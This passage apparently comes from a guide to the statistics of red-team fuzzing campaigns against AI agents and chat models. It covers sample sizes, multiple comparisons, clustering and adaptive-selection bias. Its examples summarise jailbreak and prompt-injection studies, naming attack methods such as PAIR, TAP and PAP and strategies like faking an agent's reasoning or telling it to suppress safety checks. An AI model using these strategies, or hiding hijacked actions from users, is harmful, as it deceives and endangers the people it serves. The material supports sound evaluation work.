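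Running both techniques on the same tasks usually reduces the number of tests needed, because a hard task then lowers both success rates. McNemar's test takes advantage of this by counting only the tasks where one technique worked and the other failed. *Learning to Inject* uses it to compare its trained attacker with the best handwritten template. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this lopsided if the two were equally good, was 0.031. An exact McNemar test gives that value when the two methods' outcomes differ on only six tasks and all six favour the same method. If that happened here, the result is statistically significant but based on very little data.

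### Twelve categories and 66 comparisons

A table with 12 categories contains 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2). Suppose all 12 techniques have the same true success rate and the tester runs the same number of tests of each. If each pair has a 5% risk of a false alarm, an average of 3.3 pairs will appear to differ. About 72% of such campaigns will produce at least one false difference, probably involving the highest or lowest score in the table, where readers look first.

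The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Twelve categories make 66 pairs, so the p-value for each difference must be below 0.076%. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 20% one then takes about 5,300 tests across all 12 categories, compared with 2,400 without the correction.

Holm's method is a little less strict and gives the same protection. The tester sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. In the invented campaign, a standard test for two proportions gives p-values of 0.026 for urgent wording against encoded text and 0.034 for urgent wording against page comments. There are six pairs to compare, so the smaller p-value is multiplied by six and becomes 0.15. The tester stops there, and neither difference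 is significant. The 400 tests therefore don't show that any of the four techniques works better than another.

*PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how chatbots adapt to a user's state, shows the same thing with real data. One set-up failed a safety check in 6 of 72 cases, and the unmodified models failed it in 1 of 72. The difference was sixfold, but the p-value was 0.116, or 0.579 after Holm's correction. *PresenceBench* reports the difference as a hypothesis to test, not as a finding that the set-up is less safe.

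Each category needs fewer tests if the developer makes fewer comparisons. Checking only whether any of 11 techniques differs from one chosen in advance takes 11 comparisons instead of 66, and telling 10% from 20% then takes about 340 tests per category instead of 440. The developer has to choose that technique before seeing the results, because a tester who looks at the results and then compares only the highest and lowest scores has in effect made all 66 comparisons.

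### The chance that the next test finds something new

A tester may also want to know whether it is worth continuing a campaign at all. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces one answer to the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma machine and needed to estimate the probability of events they had never seen. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought their estimator to software fuzzing by way of ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. It is very simple:

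chance that the next test finds a new kind = kinds seen exactly once ÷ tests

This estimate works because any completed test can be treated as if it were the next one. Its result would be new only if no other test had produced the same kind. The share of completed tests whose kind of result appeared only once is therefore a good guess at the chance that the next test will produce a new kind.

Suppose the tester sorts the 63 hijacks in the invented campaign by the attacker's goal and the tool the agent misused, and finds 14 kinds, six of which occurred once. The chance that the next test produces a new kind of hijack is about 6 ÷ 400 = 1.5%, or one in 67. Finer sorting would give more kinds and a higher estimate, so the tester should fix the definition of a kind beforehand.

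Böhme's main example is a week-long campaign against a library that reads image files, where each kind is a different path through the program. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had followed 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would follow a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was less than one in a million. A related formula, which also uses the paths seen twice, estimates the total number of paths. This estimate was less steady, as the figures imply a total of about 6,370 at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the first estimate was too high and the second too low.

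Good–Turing estimation assumes that every test is drawn from the same distribution. An adaptive fuzzer breaks this assumption because it generates more payloads like those that worked. When it finds a new kind of hijack, it mutates the payload responsible and may soon produce the same kind again. Good–Turing uses the number of kinds seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next test finds a new kind, so the repeat lowers the estimate even though it provides no evidence about the kinds not yet found.

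In 2018, Böhme thought the estimates held up reasonably well despite this bias. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for fuzzers without feedback substantially underestimate the remaining risk when feedback guides the search. An engineer who trusted them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues describe a similar problem with estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach. For an agent campaign, one workaround is to freeze the pool of payloads, run a random batch from it and apply the formula to that batch alone. The estimate then covers only what the existing pool can find.

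A tester who checks the estimate repeatedly and stops at the first reassuring number will often stop on one that is low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, replace the estimate with an upper limit that stays valid however often the tester checks it. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

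A version that relied mostly on automatic labels cut the number of carefully checked sessions to 896 but needed 8,943 sessions in total. The method also requires tests that resemble the agent's real use or differ from it in a known way, and a fuzzer that keeps inventing payloads produces neither kind.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Splitting tests equally between categories is a good default, because the category with fewer tests limits how precisely the two can be compared. The invented campaign ran 280 tests in total on urgent wording and split instructions, but the comparison was no more precise than one with 100 tests of each.

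Splitting tests equally among many categories can leave too few in each for any comparison to be reliable. A tester with 12 techniques and 2,000 tests for measuring them after the search ends can give each technique about 166 tests. With a correction for all 66 pairwise comparisons, that is enough to tell a 10% success rate from a 28% rate, but not from one much lower than 28%.

The tester could instead work in two stages. The first gives every technique 60 tests, 720 in all, so a technique with no hijacks has an upper limit of about 5% on its true success rate. The second divides the remaining 1,280 tests among the three techniques with the highest scores, or about 425 each. With only three comparisons to correct for, telling a 20% success rate from a 30% one takes about 390 tests per technique. The final scores for these three should come from the second stage alone, because a technique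 that reached the top three probably had some luck in the first.

The other nine techniques keep wide intervals, such as 2% to 14% for three hijacks in 60 tests. The first stage can also drop the wrong technique, since one with a true rate of 20% would score below one with a true rate of 10% about 5% of the time. If a technique could do severe damage even when it rarely works, the tester should give it enough tests to rule out the rate that matters, such as 299 for a rate of 1%, wherever it ranks.

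A budget of 400 tests is too small for 12 categories. Each would get 33 tests, and a category with no hijacks could still have a true attack success rate of almost 9%. The tester would do better to merge the 12 techniques into three or four broader categories before the first test.

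## How much results vary between repeats

The 15% to 26% interval for urgent wording in the previous section was calculated as if the 220 tests were independent. In a real campaign, many tests share a payload or a seed, so the uncertainty is usually larger.

### Three kinds of repeat

A tester can repeat an experiment at three levels.

| What the tester repeats | What stays the same | What the spread of results shows |
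|---|---|---|
| One payload on one task | Everything except random variation in the run | How reliably that payload works |
| The technique, with a different payload | The category and the search that wrote the payloads | How much success depends on the exact text |
| The whole campaign, with new random choices | The starting seeds, settings and budget | How much the score depends on the path the search took |

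Suppose an urgent message about a late delivery happens to work early in a campaign. The fuzzer writes 30 variations of it, so most of the urgent payloads mention deliveries. When the tester restarts the campaign, the same message fails its first test, and the fuzzer builds on a message about an expired password instead. If delivery messages work better on this agent than password messages, urgent wording will score higher in the first campaign.

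A tester can't learn from the first campaign's log how much results vary between repeats. A longer run would measure that campaign's payloads more precisely, but it would still be only one search, and the tester can't calculate a spread from a single result. Long campaigns might all arrive at similar payloads regardless of their first steps, but the tester can only find out by restarting one and comparing the results.

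### Success rates for individual payloads

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured each attack's success rate separately by running it 50 times. GPT-4o wrote the 384 attacks, and the target was a simulated application that also ran on GPT-4o. Many attacks almost never worked, while a smaller group worked much more often.

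The average of these 384 rates estimates the same quantity as running every attack once, so the repeats don't change what the overall score means. They do show whether the score comes from a few reliable payloads or many that work occasionally. If a few are reliable, a developer can look for what they have in common.

Measuring each attack's success rate can also improve a search. Freenor and colleagues paired attacks that had similar texts but different success rates, and asked a model to use the contrast to improve the instructions for writing attacks. This raised the average success rate more than using pairs in which one attack had worked and the other had failed on a single try. But it required testing each original attack 50 times instead of once, so a fuzzer with a fixed budget might do better to try more attacks.

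GPT-4o was also the judge in this study, with sampling turned on. Some of the variation between runs may therefore come from the judge.

### Variation that comes from the judge

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four jailbreak methods on five chat models, with two versions of Meta's Llama Guard classifier as judges. When they counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge classified it as harmful ten times out of ten, the success rate was 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The rate for one method, PAIR, fell from 96% to 80%.

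The drop came from the judge giving different verdicts on borderline responses. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, requiring ten verdicts gave exactly the same rate as requiring one. The drop therefore doesn't show how often a jailbreak would work if someone tried it again.

They conclude that a single verdict overstates the success rate, but that depends on whether the borderline responses are harmful. In their example, seven of ten responses are clearly harmful, and the judge calls each of the other three harmful half the time. With single verdicts, the success rate varies between 70% and 100% and averages 85%. If a response counts only when all ten verdicts call it harmful, the rate is almost always 70%, because a borderline response passes only about once in a thousand attempts. The 70% is correct only if none of the three borderline responses is really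 harmful. Averaging several verdicts would reduce the noise without assuming this.

Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes most of this variation, but the judge can then repeat the same mistake every time, so the tester still has to check a sample by hand. A final-state check doesn't vary in this way.

Repeated checks also helped during the search. Accepting a jailbreak only after ten successes in a row, instead of after one, raised the attack methods' strict success rate by 12 to 30 points. A fuzzer could retest a successful payload a few times before using it as a seed.

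### Restarting the search

Monteuuis and colleagues also ran the attacks with five random seeds. For most combinations of attack, model and judge, the success rates differed by at most 20 percentage points between seeds, but for one group they differed by 50. The evaluation used only ten harmful requests, so 20 points is two requests. The ranking of the methods stayed the same across seeds. Monteuuis and colleagues advise averaging over at least three seeds when the absolute rate matters.

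*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of a test in which a language model poses as a relative, colleague or official and tries to talk an agent into sending money or revealing passwords. Each repeat uses the same written plan, but the attacker improvises the conversation, so the messages differ. The table shows the results of three runs.

| Model behind the agent | Setting | Average attack success rate | Standard deviation between runs |
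|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Social apps | 13.3% | 5.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | Agent's own spending money | 33.3% | 0 points |
| GLM-5 | Social apps | 13.3% | 5.8 points |
| GLM-5 | Agent's own spending money | 11.1% | 9.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Social apps | 53.3% | 11.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent's own spending money | 38.9% | 9.6 points |

The percentages are consistent with ten tasks in the first setting and six in the second, so one task would change the rate by 10 points in the first and 17 in the second. A standard deviation of 5.8 then means that two runs agreed and the third differed by one task. If the remaining tasks vary about as much, the success rate over all 160 tasks in one language would typically shift by about two points between runs, while the rate for a category of ten tasks would shift by much more.

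Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the results follow a bell curve, the true value could be from about half to six times the measured one. The measured standard deviation of zero for GPT-5.4 is therefore weak evidence that its rate is stable.

Researchers have long faced this problem when comparing software fuzzers. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 fuzzing papers, nearly three fifths of which seemed to compare single runs. In its own experiments with two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, performance varied substantially between runs with identical settings. Some differences between the two fuzzers' averages were not statistically significant.

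Even ten runs can give a misleading ranking. In *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), the fuzzers AFL and Fairfuzz clearly outperformed AFLFast after ten trials, but after 30 the three performed equally well. The study advises testers with very limited resources to increase the number of trials before increasing their length.

Many researchers have not followed such advice. *SoK* (2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023, found a "surprising disregard" for the guidelines on statistical tests. It also tried to reproduce the claims of eight papers and could not fully do so. Among the agent studies described earlier, Hofer and colleagues repeated each tailored search four times, and Syros and colleagues ran MUZZLE five times on each combination of task and goal. These counts are much better than one run, but still low by the standards of software fuzzing.

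### Repeats made at the same time

Repeats can share a problem unrelated to the payloads. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each on the same hacking exercise. The rate of complete success ranged from 25% for one model to 85% for another. These are not hijack rates, because the models were the attackers.

One model succeeded at one part of the exercise in 84% of its first 50 runs but only 54% of its second 50. A tester who had stopped after 50 would have calculated a Wilson interval of 71% to 92%, well above the later result. An overloaded server at the model's provider caused the drop. Of the 1,135 requests, 91 failed, which cut short 39 of the 100 runs. An early draft of Erdem's paper counted these errors as safety refusals.

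An outage while the fuzzer is testing one technique, such as encoded text, could be mistaken for the agent resisting attacks, which would give that technique a low score. Testers should record service errors separately and rerun the affected tests. They should also test the techniques in random order and spread the repeats over several days.

Erdem recommends at least 30 runs of each configuration. At a success rate near 50%, this gives a margin of error of about 18 points, enough to distinguish a rate of 75% from one of 35%. For smaller differences, Erdem recommends closer to 100 runs. These numbers assume independent runs, and 30 runs of one payload measure only that payload's success rate.

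### Why 220 tests can be worth only 55

Suppose the 220 tests of urgent wording in the invented campaign were 20 payloads run 11 times each, with these results:

| Hijacks in 11 runs | Number of payloads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 |

The three best payloads produced half of the 44 hijacks. Without them, the success rate would have been 12% instead of 20%. The result depends heavily on which 20 payloads the fuzzer happened to write, and the usual confidence interval doesn't account for this.

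Statisticians call this clustering. They measure it with the intraclass correlation, which describes how similar results are within a group, here the runs of one payload. It is 0 if two runs of the same payload are no more alike than runs of different payloads, and 1 if every payload either always works or never does. With r runs of each payload, a tester can estimate it as:

correlation = (B − W) ÷ (B + (r − 1) × W)

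B is r times the variance of the payloads' success rates. W is the average of rate × (1 − rate) across the payloads, multiplied by r ÷ (r − 1). For urgent wording, B is about 0.65 and W is about 0.115, which gives a correlation of 0.3.

The design effect then shows how much clustering increases the variance of the score:

design effect = 1 + (runs per payload − 1) × correlation

The design effect here is 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4, so the 220 tests give as much information as 220 ÷ 4 = 55 independent ones. The score is still 20%, but the Wilson interval widens from 15–26% to 12–32%.

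More runs of these 20 payloads would help very little. With a correlation of 0.3, no number of runs would give more precision than about 67 independent tests (20 ÷ 0.3). Running 220 different payloads once each would avoid this form of clustering.

The design effect also increases the number of tests needed for a comparison. According to the previous section, 200 tests per category are enough to tell a 10% success rate from a 20% one. With the same correlation, the tester would need about 800 per category if each payload runs 11 times, or 320 if each runs three times.

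Tests can also cluster by task. If all 220 tests used the same ten user tasks, a task that was unusually easy to attack would raise the success rate of every payload tested on it. Payloads from the same seed may also behave alike.

### Resampling whole payloads

Bootstrapping gives an interval without an explicit estimate of the correlation. The tester draws 20 payloads at random from the original 20, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The tester includes all 11 results for a payload each time it is drawn. The tester then computes the score for this sample, repeats the process 10,000 times and uses the range containing the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

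For the 20 payloads above, resampling whole payloads gives an interval of about 10% to 31%, close to the one from the design effect. Resampling the 220 tests individually would give a narrower interval, about 15% to 25%, because it treats the tests as independent. With far fewer than 20 payloads, even resampling whole payloads tends to give an interval that is too narrow.

Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this method in *MemForm* for attacks on an agent's long-term memory. Some test cases contain several questions, so they resample whole cases 10,000 times. For one type of attack on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rate was 31.7%, with an interval of 25.5% to 38.0%.

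The cases are not fully independent either, because all 1,016 come from 235 scenarios. The five attack types average 203 cases each, which is consistent with each type having at most one case per scenario. If so, resampling cases is reasonable for each type's score. But the average over all five types uses many scenarios several times, so its interval may be too narrow. Resampling whole scenarios would account for this.

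Pan and colleagues also note that their system can reuse a saved response when it receives an identical input, so matching results in one of their checks were not independent repeats. A tester who reruns payloads should turn off this caching, because it would make every payload look consistent.

### When a multilevel model is better

The right interval also depends on whether the score describes only the payloads tested or similar payloads in general. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the US standards agency's publication AI 800-3, makes the same distinction between a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval is about 16% to 24% for the success rate of these 20 payloads, but the same data give 12% to 32% for urgent wording in general. Running each payload more often narrows the first interval much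 more than the second.

AI 800-3 demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, a kind of multilevel model that can estimate several sources of variation at once. For a fuzzing campaign, the model could be:

log-odds of a hijack = technique + payload + task + campaign

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each technique has its own average log-odds, and each payload, task and campaign shifts the log-odds up or down. The model estimates the typical size of these shifts.

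This separation can reveal differences that an average hides. In an example from NIST, a group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. In the table set, the models answered any one question more consistently, but their performance varied more from question to question. For payloads, the table pattern would be a few texts that nearly always work, and the fallacy pattern would be many that work occasionally.

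A multilevel model is most useful when tests share both payloads and tasks, or when some payloads have many more runs than others, as happens in an adaptive search. It also pulls extreme results from small samples towards the average, so a payload that succeeded in its only test doesn't get an estimated success rate of 100%.

The model requires more assumptions than resampling. The usual version assumes that differences between payloads follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale. This may fit poorly if many payloads almost never work and a separate group often does, a pattern Freenor and colleagues found. They suggest combining several curves instead. With 20 or more payloads and only one kind of clustering, resampling is simpler and usually good enough.

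### Dividing tests between payloads, runs and campaigns

After the search, a tester has to decide how many campaigns to measure, how many payloads to take from each and how often to run each payload. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is:

standard error = √(C² ÷ c + P² ÷ (c × p) + R² ÷ (c × p × r))

c is the number of campaigns, p is the number of payloads per campaign and r is the number of runs per payload. C, P and R are the standard deviations between campaigns, between payloads and between runs of one payload. For a success rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.3, P is 22 percentage points and R is 33. The table also uses an invented value of 5 points for C.

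| Campaigns | Payloads from each | Runs per payload | Total tests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 240 | 7.3 points |
| 1 | 20 | 1,200 | 24,000 | 7.0 points |
| 1 | 80 | 3 | 240 | 6.0 points |
| 1 | 240 | 1 | 240 | 5.6 points |
| 4 | 20 | 3 | 240 | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 60 | 1 | 240 | 3.6 points |

Spreading the original 240 tests over four campaigns reduces the error by more than three points, while running the same 20 payloads a hundred times as often reduces it by only 0.3. But the table leaves out the resources used by the searches, and each campaign needs its own search with the full budget. Splitting one budget equally among four searches would probably produce weaker payloads, and the score would then measure a shorter campaign.

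With a fixed number of tests, running each payload once gives the most precise category score. Repeats are worthwhile when payloads are expensive to produce, and the best number of runs is roughly:

runs per payload = √(cost of a new payload ÷ cost of a run × (1 − correlation) ÷ correlation)

If creating a new payload takes the same resources as four runs and the correlation is 0.3, this gives √(4 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about three runs per payload. Estimating the correlation also requires at least two runs per payload.

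A reasonable starting layout for each technique is therefore four campaigns, with 20 payloads from each and three runs per payload. Suppose the four campaigns produce 7, 11, 13 and 17 hijacks in 60 tests each. The simplest analysis treats each campaign's score as one observation, which includes all three kinds of variation. The average is 20%, and the 95% interval is 9% to 31%, using the wider margin needed with only four observations.

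The campaign scores have a standard deviation of 6.9 points. Differences between payloads and runs alone would produce about 6.5, so there is little sign that restarting the search matters, although four campaigns can't rule it out. The tester should therefore try new payloads next. If the standard deviation had been much larger than 6.5 points, the tester should have added campaigns first. A tester who has run only one campaign can't make this comparison, and should start by adding a second, and preferably a third and fourth. More runs of the same payloads should come last, unless the developer needs to know how reliably a particular payload works.

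## Comparing categories when the fuzzer chose what to test

A fuzzer finds hijacks efficiently by dropping techniques that fail early and running more tests on those that succeed. This makes some category scores too low and others too high, so a reader can't correct them all in the same direction.

### Techniques dropped after early failures

Suppose a technique has a true success rate of 20%, and the fuzzer runs a second test only if the first succeeds.

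| First test | Second test | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Not run | 80% | 0% |
| Succeeds | Fails | 16% | 50% |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 4% | 100% |

The expected score is 0.16 × 50% + 0.04 × 100% = 12%, well below the true 20%. If the first test fails, the technique keeps its score of 0% because the fuzzer never tries it again. If the first test succeeds, the fuzzer tests the technique a second time, which usually lowers the score.

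Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this happens with many ways of choosing tests. An option's expected score is too low if good results make it more likely to be chosen again and, when it isn't chosen, its results don't affect which other option is. In their smallest example, two options get one test each and the one that scores better gets a third test, with ties going to the first option. If the true success rates are 20% and 10%, the expected scores are 19.2% and 6.4%, so a technique that is twice as effective as the other looks three times as effective.

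Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that upper confidence bound rules, the family that includes UCB1, have this effect. They also give its size:

bias = −covariance(score, number of tests) ÷ expected number of tests

In the 20% example, the covariance is 0.096 and the expected number of tests is 1.2, so the bias is −0.096/1.2, or −8 percentage points. Dividing total hijacks by total tests across many such campaigns would give the correct 20%, because campaigns that stopped after one failure would then count for less.

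A campaign's stopping rule can inflate a score instead. In another of Shin and colleagues' examples, a tester alternates between two options and stops the first time a particular one succeeds. If that option's true success rate is 20%, its expected score is 40%.

### Luck at the top of the table

Even when every category gets the same number of tests, the highest score in a table is probably too high. If 12 categories all have a true success rate of 10% and each gets 20 tests, the highest score averages about 22% and the lowest about 1%, a large gap between categories that are equally effective. With 200 tests each, the highest score would still average nearly 14%. If the tester retested the top-scoring category, its expected score would be 10%.

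The two biases can occur in the same table. Suppose 12 techniques all have a true rate of 20%, and the fuzzer drops each one after a first failure, as in the previous example. The average score is still 12%, but the highest of the 12 scores averages 66%. Shin and colleagues conclude that the overall bias can be positive or negative when a program chooses the tests, decides when to stop and picks an option to report.

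### Payloads that get more development

A fuzzer also improves the payloads it keeps returning to. If it mutates urgent messages 200 times and encoded ones ten times, the urgent payloads may be more effective because of the extra mutations. Their higher score would be accurate for those payloads, but it wouldn't show that urgency works better than encoding. Running the same payloads more often would make the scores more precise without correcting for the unequal development. Development can have a large effect. In CAISI's hijacking tests, new attacks written for the target model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

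Developing attacks through mutation also limits what a statistical correction can do after the campaign. Nie and colleagues tested a correction based on the rule that chose each test, and it removed between 82% and 98% of the bias in short simulations. But the tester has to know the rule and add random noise to its choices in advance. The method also assumes that each option's success rate stays the same, whereas mutation is meant to raise it.

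### Adaptive and fixed attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, June 2026) compared four kinds of automated attack using 7,826 harmful requests. It measured jailbreaks of chat models, so its rates don't show how often the same models would be hijacked as agents, but they are a good example of how unequal effort affects a comparison.

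Two of the attacks, TAP and PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), are adaptive. TAP, described in the second section, had up to three rounds here. PAIR rewrites a prompt after each refusal and ran in eight parallel streams of up to 12 rounds each. PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts) rewords each request once, for example by appealing to authority, and gets no feedback. H4RM3L applies six fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or splitting it up.

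The table uses the 2026 revised edition of Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, which added Fable 5.1. An attempt counts as a success if at least four of five judge models rate the answer as harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 667 of 7,826 (8.5%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.0%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.8%) |
| PAIR | 333 of 4,346 (7.7%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.7%) | Not run |
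| PAP | 235 of 7,826 (3.0%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.4%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.6%) |
| H4RM3L | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |

The adaptive attacks did far better than the fixed disguises. H4RM3L made up 70% of the attempts against Opus 4.8 but only 6% of the successes. This lowers the pooled success rate to 2.0%, while the unweighted average of the four attacks' success rates is 4.8%.

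However, an attempt means something different in each row. One PAIR attempt can use up to 96 prompts and one TAP attempt is an entire tree search, while an H4RM3L attempt is a single prompt. H4RM3L also gets six attempts at each request, one per disguise. If its 80 successes against Opus 4.8 were all on different requests, it succeeded on 1.0% of requests. TAP's success rate would then be about eight times H4RM3L's instead of fifty times, and TAP's extra prompts could account for some of that difference.

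The extra rounds matter most in the comparison with PAP. About half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came in its first round. If TAP had stopped after that round, its success rate against Fable 5.1 would have been a little under 5%, below PAP's 7.6%. Against Fable 5, TAP would still have been well ahead of PAP.

PAIR and TAP weren't tested on the same requests. A software bug stopped PAIR's run against Fable 5 after 27 of 55 subcategories. The published rates imply that PAIR covered four of the ten main categories in full, and in those it succeeded 158 times and TAP 121 times. TAP is slightly ahead on Fable 5 in the table, but PAIR did better on the requests both attempted. Against Opus 4.8, where PAIR covered 38 subcategories, TAP is still ahead after a similar adjustment.

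The judges also had a large effect on the results. A separate scorer guides each attack, and only the answers it flags go to the five judges. The judges confirmed 54% of TAP's flagged answers from Opus 4.8 but only 16% of PAIR's. Working backwards, the scorer must have flagged about half of PAIR's attempts and 16% of TAP's, so PAIR would have looked three times as effective as TAP without the judges. PAIR also stops once the scorer reports a success, so false alarms may have ended some searches too early.

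The June edition counted a success when two of three judges agreed, and it reported a success rate of about 11% for TAP against Opus 4.8. One of those judges had confirmed nearly everything the scorer flagged, so Franco replaced the panel.

The comparison between models also depends on whether attempts that got no reply are counted, because a model that returns nothing can't give a harmful answer. Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of the TAP and PAP attempts, and Fable 5 replied to 56%. Among the attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5. Fable 5's apparent advantage against TAP therefore comes mostly from replying less often, which still protects its users.

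Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacker model than the other two targets, so its higher success rates may be partly due to the attacker. PAP's success rate was 18 times as high against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, while TAP's was less than twice as high. An attacker that writes better prompts could easily help PAP more than TAP, because PAP gets only one try and TAP can revise a weak prompt, though Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped both about equally. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the increase is due to the attacker.

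### A competition in which people chose the techniques

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Gray Swan competition mentioned in the first section. In most scenarios, a hijack counted only if the agent also hid the harmful action from its user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

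Of all attempts, 3.2% were judged successful. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only a quarter of their attempts. Among submitted attempts, the success rate was 12.8%.

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the attacks with 27 strategies, an average of four per attempt. Text that imitates the agent's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. Telling the agent to suppress its safety checks succeeded in 4.1% of attempts, and offering rewards or threatening punishment succeeded in 4.0%. Each of these three strategies appeared in between 6,500 and 14,000 attempts, which is too few to rank rates this close.

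The lead of all three strategies over the average is also hard to interpret, because people chose where to use each one. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that use business and household tools and 2.5% of attempts on coding agents. A strategy with no effect on success would score 4.4% and rank first if people made 80% of their attempts with it on tool-using agents and 20% on coding agents.

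Participants' skill has a similar effect. A few strong participants disproportionately influenced the results, and anyone could use a favourite strategy many times. A strategy popular with these participants would score well even if it added little to their attacks.

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models that could handle them, including two new ones. Imitating the agent's reasoning was no longer the most successful strategy, with a success rate of 27%. Three others reached about 30%: giving the agent the exact tool call to make, imitating the markers that separate parts of its input, and faking earlier messages. The retest compared the strategies on nearly the same targets, but most of the attacks had originally succeeded against the less robust models, so the new ranking isn't reliable either.

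The retest also shows the effect of selecting only attacks that had succeeded. Every attack had already worked on the model it was written for, but many failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on that same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least 50% of the attacks worked again, a rate the researchers describe as on par with that of several weaker models.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions for finding out what dedicated attackers can do, particularly against models that resist known attacks. Competitions work well for this because participants are free to abandon a failing idea, but that freedom also makes competitions a poor way to compare ideas.

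### When a new judge reverses the ranking

A fuzzer's choices also depend on its oracle. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on three small open models, with 50 requests per model, and evaluated the answers with three procedures. Keyword matching counts an answer as a successful attack if it contains no listed refusal phrase. A classifier trained on human preferences rates the risk of one selected answer. A Qwen3 model judges whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is.

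| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (stories within stories) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (a genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
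| Examples of harmful answers | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation goes from first place under keyword matching to last under the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read the 50 answers selected from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal, but they don't help an attacker.

A fuzzer that used keyword matching as its oracle would have given translation the most tests and kept mutating translation payloads. Rejudging the saved answers would correct the success rates, but it wouldn't add the PAP tests that the fuzzer could have run instead.

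PAP's first place under the Qwen3 judge is uncertain too, because the same Qwen3 model wrote PAP's prompts and the study didn't independently validate the model's judgments.

The number of answers allowed per request could also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, one of the three models, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers each, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one answer each. When both had at most five answers, DeepInception reached 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. That change also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole drop. The study ran each experiment only once.

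### Search first, then measure

The remedy is to separate the search from the measurement:

1. Search each category separately, with the same budget and the same model writing the payloads.
2. Choose the same number of payloads from each category, using a rule written down before the search.
3. Freeze the payloads, so that nothing changes them after this point.
4. Run every category the same number of times on the same held-out tasks, in random order.
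5. Calculate the scores from these new runs alone.

Equal numbers of tests prevent early failures from lowering a score, and new runs remove the luck that helped a payload get selected. Held-out tasks matter because the search may have found wording that suits only the tasks used in the search. Equal search budgets give each technique a similar chance to develop, but two searches can run the agent equally often while one makes many more calls to the model that writes the payloads. The tester should equalise the resource that matters most to a real attacker and report how much of the others each search used.

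A category whose search found nothing should still be measured, using its most promising payloads or its original seeds. Otherwise, the table would leave out the techniques with the unluckiest searches.

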